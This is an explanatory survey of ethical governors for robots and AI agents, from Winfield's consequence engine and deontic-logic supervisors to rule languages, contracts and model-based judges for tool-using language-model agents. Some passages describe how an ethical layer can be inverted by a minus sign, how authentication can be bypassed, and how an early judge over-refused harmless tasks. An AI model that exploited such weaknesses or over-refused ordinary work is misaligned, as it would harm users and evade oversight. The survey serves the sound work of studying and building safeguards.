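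For each option, the layer calculated how good the outcome would be for the human (q_h) and for the assistant (q_e). It used the same curve as before, with d as the distance from the incorrect button. One line of code then combined the two into a final value q, and the experimenters tried three versions of it:

- helpful: q = q_h
- competitive: q = q_e
- aggressive: q = −q_h

Suppose the human is walking towards the incorrect button. If the assistant does nothing, the human ends up there and q_h is about 0.08. If it points to the correct button, the human changes course and q_h is close to 1, so the helpful assistant points. For the aggressive assistant, which uses the minus sign, the same options are worth −0.08 and almost −1, so it does nothing and lets the human lose. When the human was heading for the correct button, the aggressive assistant pointed to the other one. The competitive assistant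 went to the correct button itself in both cases, and got in the human's way if the human was going there too.

The robot needed no new skill for any of this. To help someone, it has to predict what that person will do and measure what is good for them, and both abilities are just as useful for cheating them. The check therefore protects people only as long as someone trustworthy controls its code.

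Arkin's governor has the same weakness, since anyone who can edit its memory can delete a prohibition, but the damage is more limited. Because the governor can only veto, inverting it lets through harmful actions that the controller proposes, whereas an inverted consequence engine searches for harmful actions and makes the robot carry them out. In the published version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) similarly argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable to cyber-attack" because a few rules determine so much of their behaviour. Their worst case is a hacker who changes the ethics settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars. They also worry about owners who adjust the settings themselves, and about manufacturers who hide a subtler change than an added minus sign, as Volkswagen did with its diesel emissions.

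### Authenticating the rules

In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield considered a defence in which the robot must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and is disabled if the check fails. They thought this feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. A designer who writes all the robot's software can leave out the check. Vanderelst and Winfield added in 2018 that a hacker can steal the keys.

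The two versions of the proposal handle a failed check differently. In the 2018 version, the robot keeps running without its ethical rules. This is better than running an inverted rule, and it avoids stranding the robot whenever the network goes down. But an attacker who can't forge the rules could still disable them by cutting the connection.

Authentication also covers only the rules, not the information the assistant acts on. If someone tells the helpful assistant that the wrong button is the right one, it will send the human there even if its code is unaltered. Some later designs fetch the rule text from a blockchain instead of a single server, which makes the text harder to alter but doesn't protect the assistant from false information.

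In 2016 the two authors still advocated ethical robots, provided that legislation backed them up. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, even with strong governance. That conclusion seems too sweeping for this evidence. A hacker could also turn a driverless car without an ethical layer into a weapon, and the experiments didn't measure how much harder that would be than with an ethical layer.

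### Replacing the single score

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the layer in the main follow-up, *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). Simulating every available action had worked for 30 grid points, but they doubted it would work in most real settings. In their design, the controller proposes its usual tasks, and a separate planner adds three interception points only if all those tasks would leave the human too close to danger.

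They also replaced the single score with a series of comparisons. Their layer first compares two options by the human's distance from danger. If both are good enough on that measure, it compares how well they carry out the human's order, and then how safe they are for the robot. A log records the options, the measurements and the rule that decided between them. Someone could still reverse a comparison, but an investigator would be much more likely to notice that than a minus sign in a formula.

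The new layer reproduced the earlier results on Nao robots, but its simulation misjudged walking times, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. The rescue still worked because the layer replanned every second. When the team added a rule that favoured arriving early and waiting, the robot intercepted the human at the planned point.

### What prediction adds to prohibitions

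The great advantage of a consequence engine is that nobody has to foresee each situation. The programmer defines what counts as harm, and the simulation works out that standing still would be harmful when, for example, a person is walking toward a hole. Someone writing prohibitions would have to think of that combination in advance. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues on practical grounds that a robot can estimate consequences, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or has virtues. His point about duties is hard to reconcile with Arkin's governor, which relies almost entirely on them.

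The engine can only predict what its model contains. The e-pucks' world model was pre-programmed, so A could not have responded to a new hole, just as Arkin's governor cannot protect a hospital that is missing from its map. Some harms have no physical outcome to simulate. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation is poor at assessing risks to people's autonomy, or to their privacy within a family. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes. The robot should perhaps make sure the owner knows the risks and then not interfere, but an engine that scores only physical danger would favour taking the cigarette away.

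Simulation speed also limits the engine. With 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle, it can test 30 actions if it looks 10 seconds ahead, but only 15 if it looks 20 seconds ahead. Any harm that would occur after the simulated period isn't counted. Batzorig and colleagues also object that both governors and consequence engines judge single actions or short plans rather than a whole course of behaviour. A prohibition needs no forecast and takes almost no time to check, so it works better when the forbidden act is easy to recognise and wrong in nearly every case.

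Developers have recently applied the same idea to language-model agents that operate computers. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get one project running. This can break other software that depends on the old version, even though the step looks harmless. In their system, a language model predicts the short-term and long-term effects of each proposed action, and the agent has to reconsider if the predicted risk is too high. They report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

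A broader test was less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no predictions, agents that could consult predictions, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. In office-style computer tasks, the compulsory check improved rule-following for all four models tested, in one case from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. In simulated household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe successes for only one of the four. The check also used about six times as many tokens (units of text a model processes) in the computer tasks and three times as many in the household ones. Because of this overhead, *DreamGuard* (2026) proposes a predictive model that needs less computation.

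Zhao's team also found that predictions became much less reliable further into the future, which is where a predictive check is supposed to be better than a simple one. When they deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. At least part of the benefit therefore probably comes from making the agent reconsider, and prompting it to check its work might achieve that with much less computation.

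## Writing duties, exceptions and priorities in logic

The true-or-false formulas in Arkin's governor are enough for a list of bans, but not for a rule about what to do after another rule is broken, or for a rule that emergencies override. Philosophers developed deontic logic, the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, to reason about such rules. Several recent governors use a version of it.

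### Three operators

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, puts an operator in front of a statement p:

- O p means that p is obligatory
- P p means that p is permitted
- F p means that p is forbidden

Only O (obligatory) is basic. F p is short for O ¬p (p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory), and P p is short for ¬O ¬p (p is permitted if there is no duty to avoid it). If p is "the agent pays the plumber", then O p is true when the agent pays the plumber in every ideal world, meaning one in which everyone does what they should. The real world may not be ideal, so O p can be true while p is false, which is a violation.

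Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, set out the system's principles, which include these:

- If O(p → q) and O p, then O q.
- If O p, then not O ¬p.
- If q follows logically from p, then O q follows from O p.

The principle that every logical consequence of a duty is also a duty leads to Ross's paradox. Suppose you ought to mail a letter. "Mail it or burn it" follows logically from "mail it", so you also ought to mail it or burn it, and you can fulfil this second duty by burning the letter. A governor that gave an agent credit for each duty it fulfilled would therefore give it credit for burning the letter.

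### Chisholm's puzzle

A more serious problem comes from contrary-to-duty obligations, duties that arise only when someone has violated another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example of having to pay a fine for returning library books late. Governors need such rules because operators override them, sensors fail, and some situations leave an agent no way to comply.

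In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man called Jones:

- Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
- It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
- If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
- Jones does not go.

Nothing is wrong with this story. Jones has let his neighbours down, and he shouldn't make it worse by having them wait for him. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the natural translation is:

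O g

O(g → t)

¬g → O ¬t

¬g

O g and O(g → t) imply O t, so Jones ought to tell them. But ¬g and ¬g → O ¬t imply O ¬t, so he ought not to tell them. Since O t rules out O ¬t, the four sentences contradict each other.

The duty to tell comes from the ideal world, where Jones goes, and the duty not to tell comes from the real one, where he stays at home. Standard deontic logic uses the same operator for both duties.

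The translation writes the two conditional duties in different forms, so an obvious repair is to write them the same way. One option is to write "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" as g → O t. In this logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Jones doesn't go, so the sentence is true whatever duty it assigns him. The other option is to write the duty not to tell as O(¬g → ¬t). This follows from O g alone, because g logically implies ¬g → ¬t. Either way, one of Chisholm's sentences becomes redundant, although in English each of them adds something. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in many similar systems the sentences also either contradict each other or stop being independent.

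One common remedy is a special operator for conditional duties, O(t/g), read as "t is obligatory if g". This operator isn't built from O and the ordinary if-then, so the steps above no longer follow. Other remedies attach times to the duties, or distinguish what an agent does from what is merely the case.

### Conflicts and exceptions

Duties can also conflict when nobody has done anything wrong. In a case that Hatschka and colleagues call Plato's dilemma, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but your child needs to go to hospital. If d stands for "you go to dinner", the promise gives O d. The emergency gives O ¬d, because going to the hospital rules out dinner.

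When a duty to attend a dinner (d) conflicts with a duty to miss it for an emergency at the hospital (¬d), the hospital should take priority by common sense. Standard deontic logic cannot express that the emergency matters more than the dinner. Instead, the conflict makes everything obligatory, which is known as deontic explosion. For any statement q, d logically implies "if not d, then q", so O d (d is obligatory) gives O(¬d → q). Combined with O ¬d, this gives O q. A payment agent with one such conflict in its rules would therefore have a duty to send the company's money to a stranger.

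It has no good way to express exceptions either, and programmers can easily confuse an exception with a contrary-to-duty rule. Hatschka and colleagues show the difference with a puzzle about holiday cottages. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a seaside owner who puts up a fence does nothing wrong. The rule about white fences is a contrary-to-duty rule, so an inland owner with a white fence still breaks the ban, though less seriously than one with a green fence.

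The mistake could be expensive for the company with the invoice agent. The agent's rules might be to pay no more than 100 dollars a day, and to tell the owner immediately if it pays more. If a programmer encodes the duty to tell the owner as an exception to the limit, the agent can spend any amount as long as it emails the owner each time.

### Defaults and priorities

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty builds exceptions and conflicts into the logic from the start. His basic unit is the default rule, which holds unless a stronger consideration defeats it. A theory ⟨W, D, <⟩ consists of a set of facts W, a set D of defaults of the form "premise → conclusion", and a priority order < over the defaults.

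The plumber who wants 130 dollars for mending a burst pipe makes a good example:

- W: the invoice is for 130 dollars, and a pipe has burst
- δ₁: the invoice is over 100 dollars → refuse it
- δ₂: the invoice is for an emergency repair → pay it
- δ₁ < δ₂

The reasoning, somewhat simplified, is as follows. A default is triggered if the facts make its premise true, and both defaults are triggered here. One triggered default defeats another if it has higher priority and supports a conflicting conclusion. So δ₂ defeats δ₁, and the agent should pay.

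Without the burst pipe, only δ₁ is triggered and the agent should refuse. Learning a new fact can therefore overturn a conclusion, whereas in classical logic a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more. The defeated rule stays in the theory and can still apply to later invoices.

When two defaults conflict and neither has priority, the theory yields two alternative sets of conclusions. Each set is consistent, but choosing between them requires something outside the theory.

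A priority order is cruder than the weighted sums that some consequence engines use. A higher default beats any number of lower ones, however little is at stake. Hatschka and colleagues offer both in their system, which is based on answer set programming. In this method, a program describes the acceptable solutions and a solver finds them. Each duty has a level and a weight. A duty at a higher level always overrides duties at lower levels, while weights at the same level add up, so three duties of weight 1 together match one of weight 3.

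### GRACE and the therapy assistant

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, put Horty's theory at the centre of a governor for AI agents. Most of them work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. GRACE stands for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", and it has three modules:

- The Moral Module applies the default rules to what the agent observes and lists the permitted types of action, such as "protect the patient's location".
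- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which chooses a specific action of a permitted type that serves its goals.
- The Guard checks that the specific action really is of a permitted type. If it isn't, the Guard blocks it and can ask for another.

In symbols, with o for the observation and Φ for the list of permitted types:

Φ = MM(o)

proposed action = DMM(Φ, o)

final action = Guard(proposed action, Φ, o)

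The agent receives Φ before it chooses, so it can plan within the rules. Arkin's controller received information about a prohibition only when the governor vetoed an attack.

The Moral Advisor is outside the system and corrects the rules. It could be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, or a body of norms such as a constitution developed through public debate. When the agent misbehaves, the advisor supplies the action the agent took, the type of action it should have taken, and the reason.

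The paper's running example is a hypothetical language-model therapist, and its authors stress that they are not endorsing hasty use of AI in therapy. The assistant starts with the first two of these rules and acquires the third later:

| Rule | If | Then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ₁ | information X about the patient is private | protect X |
| δ₂ | the patient expresses wish X | follow X |
| δ₃ | harm X is foreseeable | report X |

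At the start δ₁ < δ₂, so a patient's wish takes priority over privacy.

A patient with depression writes: "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The message reveals where the patient will be, which counts as private, so it triggers δ₁. It doesn't trigger δ₂, because the patient hasn't asked for anything. The only permitted type of action is to protect the location. The assistant can't send help without disclosing the location, so it does nothing. The Guard checks that doing nothing discloses no private data, and approves it.

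The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module must then find which part of the system failed. Its own list of permitted types did not include "report the risk", so the fault lies in its rules. It adds δ₃ and ranks it above every rule that the case triggered. The case triggered only δ₁, so the new ranking is δ₁ < δ₃.

Later a patient sends the same message and adds a request not to intervene, which triggers all three rules. Reporting the risk (δ₃) conflicts with protecting the location (δ₁), and δ₃ defeats δ₁ because it ranks higher. Reporting also conflicts with following the patient's wish (δ₂), but δ₂ and δ₃ are not ranked against each other. The Moral Module therefore permits either type of action, reporting the risk or following the patient's wish, and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module.

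In the longer version of *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, the governed agent, an assistant, decides whether to call for help. It chooses to call because that best fits its goal of providing good therapy. The Guard could reject the call if, for instance, the number is not an emergency number, but it would also have allowed the assistant to stay silent.

Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in this because the agent can estimate how serious the risk is and whether an intervention would work, and they consider a neural network better at such judgements than a ranking of rules. They may be right, but the patient's safety then depends on the model's training in the case where a governor would be most useful. A more cautious design would pass unresolved conflicts to a person, although a patient on the way to the park can't wait long for an answer.

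The advisor could close this gap by ranking δ₃ above δ₂. Other gaps would remain, because each correction ranks only the rules that one case triggered. Three rules make three pairs to rank, and twenty make 190. A ranking can also apply too broadly. With δ₃ ranked higher, the assistant would have to report a patient who mentions a plan to get drunk on Friday and asks it not to tell anyone. Since the advisor corrects the assistant only after a failure, somebody would need to test it on these cases with simulated patients first.

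Like Arkin's governor, the Moral Module depends on an earlier step that turns observations into facts. That step has to classify a park as a private location, "please do not intervene" as a wish, and the harm as foreseeable.

Little of GRACE has been tested. Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. They are still developing the full system and plan to measure how much it slows the agent down and hurts its performance, how reliably the agent follows its rules, and how well the system takes advice from real people. They also haven't yet settled on a logic for the types of action or generated the Guard automatically from it. The therapy assistant is a worked example that shows how the parts fit together but not how often they would work.

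### Pac-Man as a vegan

Normative supervisors have much more experimental evidence behind them, though from a much simpler world. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attached one to a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The program had learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that earn rewards. Pac-Man runs through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander about. A ghost normally kills him, but after he eats one of two "power pellets" the ghosts are scared for a while, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The supervisor's rule was that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. (An earlier team had invented this "vegan" version of the game.)

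The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic, which has three kinds of rule. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules hold unless contrary evidence exists. Defeaters can only block a conclusion, which makes them useful for permissions. A priority order settles conflicts, as in Horty's theory.

This logic handles Jones without a contradiction. The rule "if Jones goes, he ought to tell them" applies only if Jones actually goes, and a duty to go does not establish that he does. The rule for staying at home applies because he does stay at home. So Jones ought to go, and ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

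A program that plays Pac-Man can only move north, south, east or west, or stop, so it cannot directly apply the rule "do not eat ghosts". The supervisor translates the rule into moves using rules of the form "x counts as y". Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 5). If Pac-Man moves north to (2, 4), the ghost could step onto the same square. Moving north therefore counts as eating a ghost, so the ban on eating ghosts becomes a ban on moving north. At every step, the supervisor removes the forbidden moves and the learned policy picks the best of the rest.

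Sometimes every move is forbidden, for instance when Pac-Man is in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then scores each move by the number of rules it would comply with minus the number it would violate, and recommends the move with the highest score as the lesser evil. This treats all violations as equally bad, which is acceptable in Pac-Man but wouldn't be for a robot that had to choose between breaking a vase and breaking someone's arm.

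Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran each version for 1,000 games. These are the results for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
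| Eat no ghosts, and avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and avoid whole areas around the power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan rule cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and barely changed how often Pac-Man won. His score fell, as expected, because he could no longer earn points for eating ghosts. The reasoning was fast enough for the game, taking about 1 millisecond on average and about 46 milliseconds in the rare cases that required choosing a lesser evil.

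The supervisor also logs every situation in which it finds no compliant move. These logs led the team to a proof that Pac-Man can be forced to break the vegan rule only when he is caught between two ghosts or in a dead end with one. An early test of the rule against eating blue ghosts revealed a different problem. Pac-Man and a blue ghost stepped onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule applied, but it was scared by the time they met, and Pac-Man ate it even though he had followed the rules.

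### When the policy doesn't know the rules

The steep drop in the table's last rows has different causes. In the version with whole areas off limits, some of the food was inside them, so Pac-Man couldn't win without breaking a rule. In the version with only the power pellets off limits, he could have won without eating them, but he usually lost.

One reason is that the forbidden squares created new dead ends where the ghosts could trap Pac-Man. The other is a general weakness of filtering. The learned policy did not account for the forbidden squares, so it would choose to cross one, the supervisor would remove that move, and the next best option was sometimes to stop. The same thing happened at the next step, so Pac-Man could stand in front of the pellet until a ghost caught him. Any agent that plans without access to its rules could get stuck like this, including a language model that keeps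 proposing the same blocked payment.

Neufeld and colleagues also tested an "all-or-nothing" exception, which lets Pac-Man eat any ghost once he has broken the vegan rule. He broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts, compared with 43 ghosts under the plain rule. The team suggests that the policy learned from the extra rewards to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. That would be worrying, because it means an agent can learn to trigger its own exceptions. But the evidence is weak, since the plain rule led to at most 43 violations and the difference between 43 and 55 could easily be chance.

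The team added a contrary-to-duty rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do it while standing still. They then replayed a recorded situation in which he couldn't avoid a violation. With the new rule, the supervisor recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken both rules. This is only one case, but standard deontic logic can't represent cases of this kind.

### Later supervisors

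A policy that doesn't know the rules can learn them in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor also works during training and punishes the agent for violations, so that it learns both to play well and to follow the rules. The test was a "benevolent" Pac-Man with a more complex set of rules, and the punishments shaped its behaviour whatever their size. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted another training method to minimise penalties for violations and demonstrated it on contrary-to-duty rules, exceptions and duties that depend on time. However, training is less flexible than an external filter, because an owner can edit the filter's rules in a minute but has to retrain an agent that has learned them.

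Hatschka and colleagues used the same game to test a supervisor based on a different logic. In 1,000 "vegan" games, where Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, he ate 31 with their supervisor and 43 with the original. That difference is again small enough to be due to chance. Their supervisor also took about a third less time. They found that even simple duties can need many lines of code, because someone has to specify every position from which a move might lead to eating a ghost.

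Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) present the most recent version in *Normative Narrator*. It also explains its decisions. They tested it on a simulated taxi that must take passengers to their destination but get to safety if there is a hurricane. The taxi can't reach a shelter instantly, so when the hurricane starts, it immediately violates its duty to be somewhere safe. A contrary-to-duty rule then requires it to head towards safety. If a passenger asks why the taxi is going the wrong way, the system explains that there is a hurricane, that a hurricane counts as an emergency, and that in an emergency the taxi must be somewhere safe.

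Over 100 test runs, violations of the duty to head for safety fell from about seven per run to none. But the share of passengers delivered fell from 98% to 55%, partly because the taxi waited in a safe place until time ran out. The rules require some of this loss, since a taxi shouldn't drive through a hurricane. Even so, the taxi's performance fell much more than that of vegan Pac-Man, which won as often as before.

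The narrator chooses the actions with the fewest violations. If several are tied, it can then consider which values the broken rules protect, and it puts safety above the duty to deliver passengers. Because values only break ties, it prefers an action that breaks one safety rule to an action that breaks two delivery rules. A designer who wants safety to come first in every case would have to compare values before counting violations.

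### Swapping the logic and dividing the work

Each of these teams had to commit to a logic, and nobody yet knows which one is best for governing machines. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that makes it easier to switch logics. It treats the deontic logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and the application as separate layers, and encodes all three in higher-order logic, a very expressive language that already has powerful theorem provers. A designer can therefore write a set of rules, test it on examples, and replace the underlying logic if the conclusions look wrong, without building a new prover.

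In one case study, Benzmüller and colleagues used LogiKEy to reason about contrary-to-duty rules in the European Union's data protection regulation. In another they encoded an ethical theory by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. The language LogiKEy uses is so expressive that no procedure can settle every question in it, and a prover may search forever. Benzmüller and colleagues report that this often isn't a problem in experiments. It would be a problem for a governor that has to produce an answer before a robot moves, so LogiKEy seems better suited to designing rules than to enforcing them.

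Dennis and Fisher instead propose separating fact-finding from ethical judgment. A central "ethical arbiter" uses explicit rules to choose between actions. It gets information from several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation. For example, a simulator could predict physical harm while a separate program tracks who would learn a patient's private information. Engineers could then improve or replace one reasoner without changing the rules.

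Their survey of earlier systems found that most of the effort had gone into making judgments. The case studies either used very simple methods to establish the facts or supplied them in advance. The Pac-Man supervisors are also given the facts, because the game provides the exact position of every ghost, whereas a therapy assistant has to rely on the patient's words alone.

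## Governors for language-model agents that use tools

On its own, a language model can only produce text. To send an email, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. An ordinary program reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. A governor can sit between the model and this program, much as Arkin's governor sat between a robot's controller and its weapons.

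Tool-using agents are in some ways easier to govern than robots. A tool call has a name and takes effect at a definite moment, so nobody has to infer the next action from motor commands. But an agent may have dozens of tools, and one of them may run any program the model writes.

### One intercepted call

Suppose an agent answers a company's email, and a customer called Dana asks for the current prices. The agent proposes this call:

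`send_email(to="dana@example.com", attachment="prices_internal.xlsx")`

The governor parses the call by separating the tool's name from the arguments and checking that each argument has the right form. It should block any call it can't parse. It then gathers the context the rules depend on, such as whether Dana works for the company and whether the file is confidential. This information should come from the company's records, not from the agent's explanation, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will probably also describe it wrongly.

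Say the company forbids sending confidential files to outsiders. Dana is an outsider and the file is confidential, so the rule applies. The governor can block the call and return the reason to the model, which may then find the public price list. It can also hold the call for an employee to review, or substitute a safer action, such as saving the email as a draft. The same check has to cover the substitute and anything the model proposes after a refusal, or the agent could get around the rule. If no rule had applied, the governor would have allowed the email.

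### Rules in a small language

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small programming language for rules of this kind. Their introductory example covers bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposed transfer. The check is the condition, in which the exclamation mark means "not", and the last part is the response. If a user tells the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob, and Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes through without interruption. If the agent picks a different Bob, such as a new colleague, it must stop and ask.

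The rule is short because most of the logic is in the function that checks its condition, `is_to_family_member`. Somebody has to write that function in Python and keep its list of relatives up to date. If it wrongly returns "true" for the colleague, the rule never applies.

Besides requesting the user's input, a rule can stop the task, run a predefined action, or give the model the rule it broke and have it plan a correction. Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a popular framework for language-model agents. AgentSpec checks the rules before each action, after each result, and when the agent declares the task finished.

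The researchers tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec dataset, 30 in each of 25 categories, and based the rules on the dataset's descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which is consistent with excluding 58 programs in two categories where the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Acting as the user, the researchers then approved 58 of the flagged programs (by coincidence the same number) as harmless. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

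The household robot test, which used the SafeAgentBench dataset, did include safe tasks. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so it failed about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would have finished without rules. One rule handled 96 of the 250 hazardous cases by letting the robot pour liquid only onto items on an approved list, which includes houseplants but not laptops.

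The third agent drove a simulated car through eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic law. With rules from an earlier project, it obeyed the law in all eight.

Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds per task for the code agent and about 10 for the household agent. The delay matters only when a rule requires consulting a person or having the model reconsider.

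Writing rules takes skilled work, so the team also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. Its rules flagged 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. In the household tasks, about 96% of what they blocked was dangerous, but they caught only about 71% of the dangerous tasks. When the model had to write a rule against pouring liquids dangerously, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rule for protecting sensitive files sometimes covered only the files in its examples. The second mistake is more worrying because nobody would notice that a file was unprotected until an agent deleted it, whereas someone would soon complain about the ban on pouring.

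Code is also harder to check than a bank transfer. One of the team's rules requires inspection when a program fetches a page from outside a list of trusted sites and then prints it. The check searches the source code for these steps. Wang and colleagues concede that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate, since programmers can write the same operation in many ways.

### Several people's rules at once

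An agent often acts under rules from several people. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a governor called AgentBound that consults three authorities before each action:

- the access permissions that the agent has received
- a "behavioral constitution", which the agent's owner writes and signs
- a contract from the website or service, which describes what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it

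Each authority returns permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. In one example, an agent proposes to launch an advertising campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's constitution requires review, so a person has to approve it. If the permissions had forbidden the campaign, the agent could not have launched it even with a person's approval.

This is a sensible way to combine rules, since adding an authority can never loosen the limits set by the others. But if each of the three authorities independently and wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, together they stop almost 3%.

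For each decision, AgentBound also issues a signed receipt that records which versions of the rules were in force. An auditor can later use the receipt to rerun the decision and check whether the result was correct. For agents that run on a schedule, the system fetches the current constitution before each run, so an owner can change a rule without authorising the agent again.

Kaul and colleagues have so far only designed this system. They define a benchmark and an "escape rate", the number of violations an agent carries out divided by the number it attempts, but leave the results for a later release. The system is not meant to handle attacks through manipulated inputs.

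### Contracts that allow for repair

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, takes a different approach to mistakes and assumes that a language model will make some. The idea comes from "design by contract", a method in which programmers state what must be true before, during and after a piece of code runs. A contract for an agent has four parts:

C = (P, I, G, R)

P contains the preconditions for starting. I contains invariants, which must hold throughout, such as never revealing personal data. G contains limits on actions, such as spending caps. Some of these rules are hard, meaning that a single violation breaches the contract. The agent may briefly break soft rules, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers. R lists the corrective actions for soft rules.

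An agent satisfies the contract to the degree (p, δ, k) if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p: it never breaks a hard rule during the session, and whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share returns to that level within k steps.

Bhardwaj shows the value of recovery with a calculation. An agent that follows its rules at each step with probability 0.99 completes 100 steps without a breach only about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366. If recovery repairs 95% of breaches in time, the probability that none goes unrepaired is at least

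1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.95

Recovery helps with tone but not with hard rules. An agent with the same 1% error rate on a spending cap would break the cap in about 63% of such sessions unless something blocked the payment first.

The evaluation used 200 scenarios and 1,980 sessions with seven models. Agents with contracts detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. That comparison is not very informative, since an agent without a contract has no checker to detect violations. Compliance with hard rules is more informative. It ranged from 88% to 100%, so some agents broke rules that a contract treats as unbreakable. Recovery success rates ranged from 17% to 100%, and the most advanced models reached 100%. Checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action. The paper's summary of its results doesn't include how much useful work the contracts prevented.

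*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) objects to systems that recover from a violation by automatically relaxing a threshold, because an attacker could provoke violations until the threshold was loose enough to allow an attack. The objection is sound, but it applies only to systems that recover this way. Bhardwaj defines recovery as a series of corrective actions, and an action such as rewriting a rude email does not relax any threshold.

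### A second model as the judge

Some rules are hard to write in any small rule language. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant for someone with a severe nut allergy. A fixed rule would need ingredient data for every product, whereas a language model can read the label. The paper's governor, the Superego, is therefore a language model. It compares the agent's plan with a written constitution, then allows, blocks or changes the plan, or asks the user.

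Users choose from a library of constitutions, such as those for vegans or Jewish dietary law, and set how strictly each applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A "universal ethical floor" applies whatever they choose. The benchmark tests used only this floor, so they don't show whether the personal constitutions or the five levels work.

The HarmBench benchmark measures how often a model gives a harmful answer to prompts meant to get past its safety training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 9.1% of about 4,000 prompts on its own and to 2.1% with the Superego. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the rate fell from 0.7% to 0.025%, a single response.

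AgentHarm is a better test of a governor because it gives agents tasks to carry out, some harmful and some harmless. With Gemini, the refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from 52.6% to 99.4%. But at first the system also refused about 75% of the harmless ones, compared with about 5% for Gemini alone. The team then revised the constitution and reported these results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4:

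| | Claude alone | With an early Superego | With the final Superego |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful tasks refused | 72.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 2.3% | 52.3% | 2.3% |

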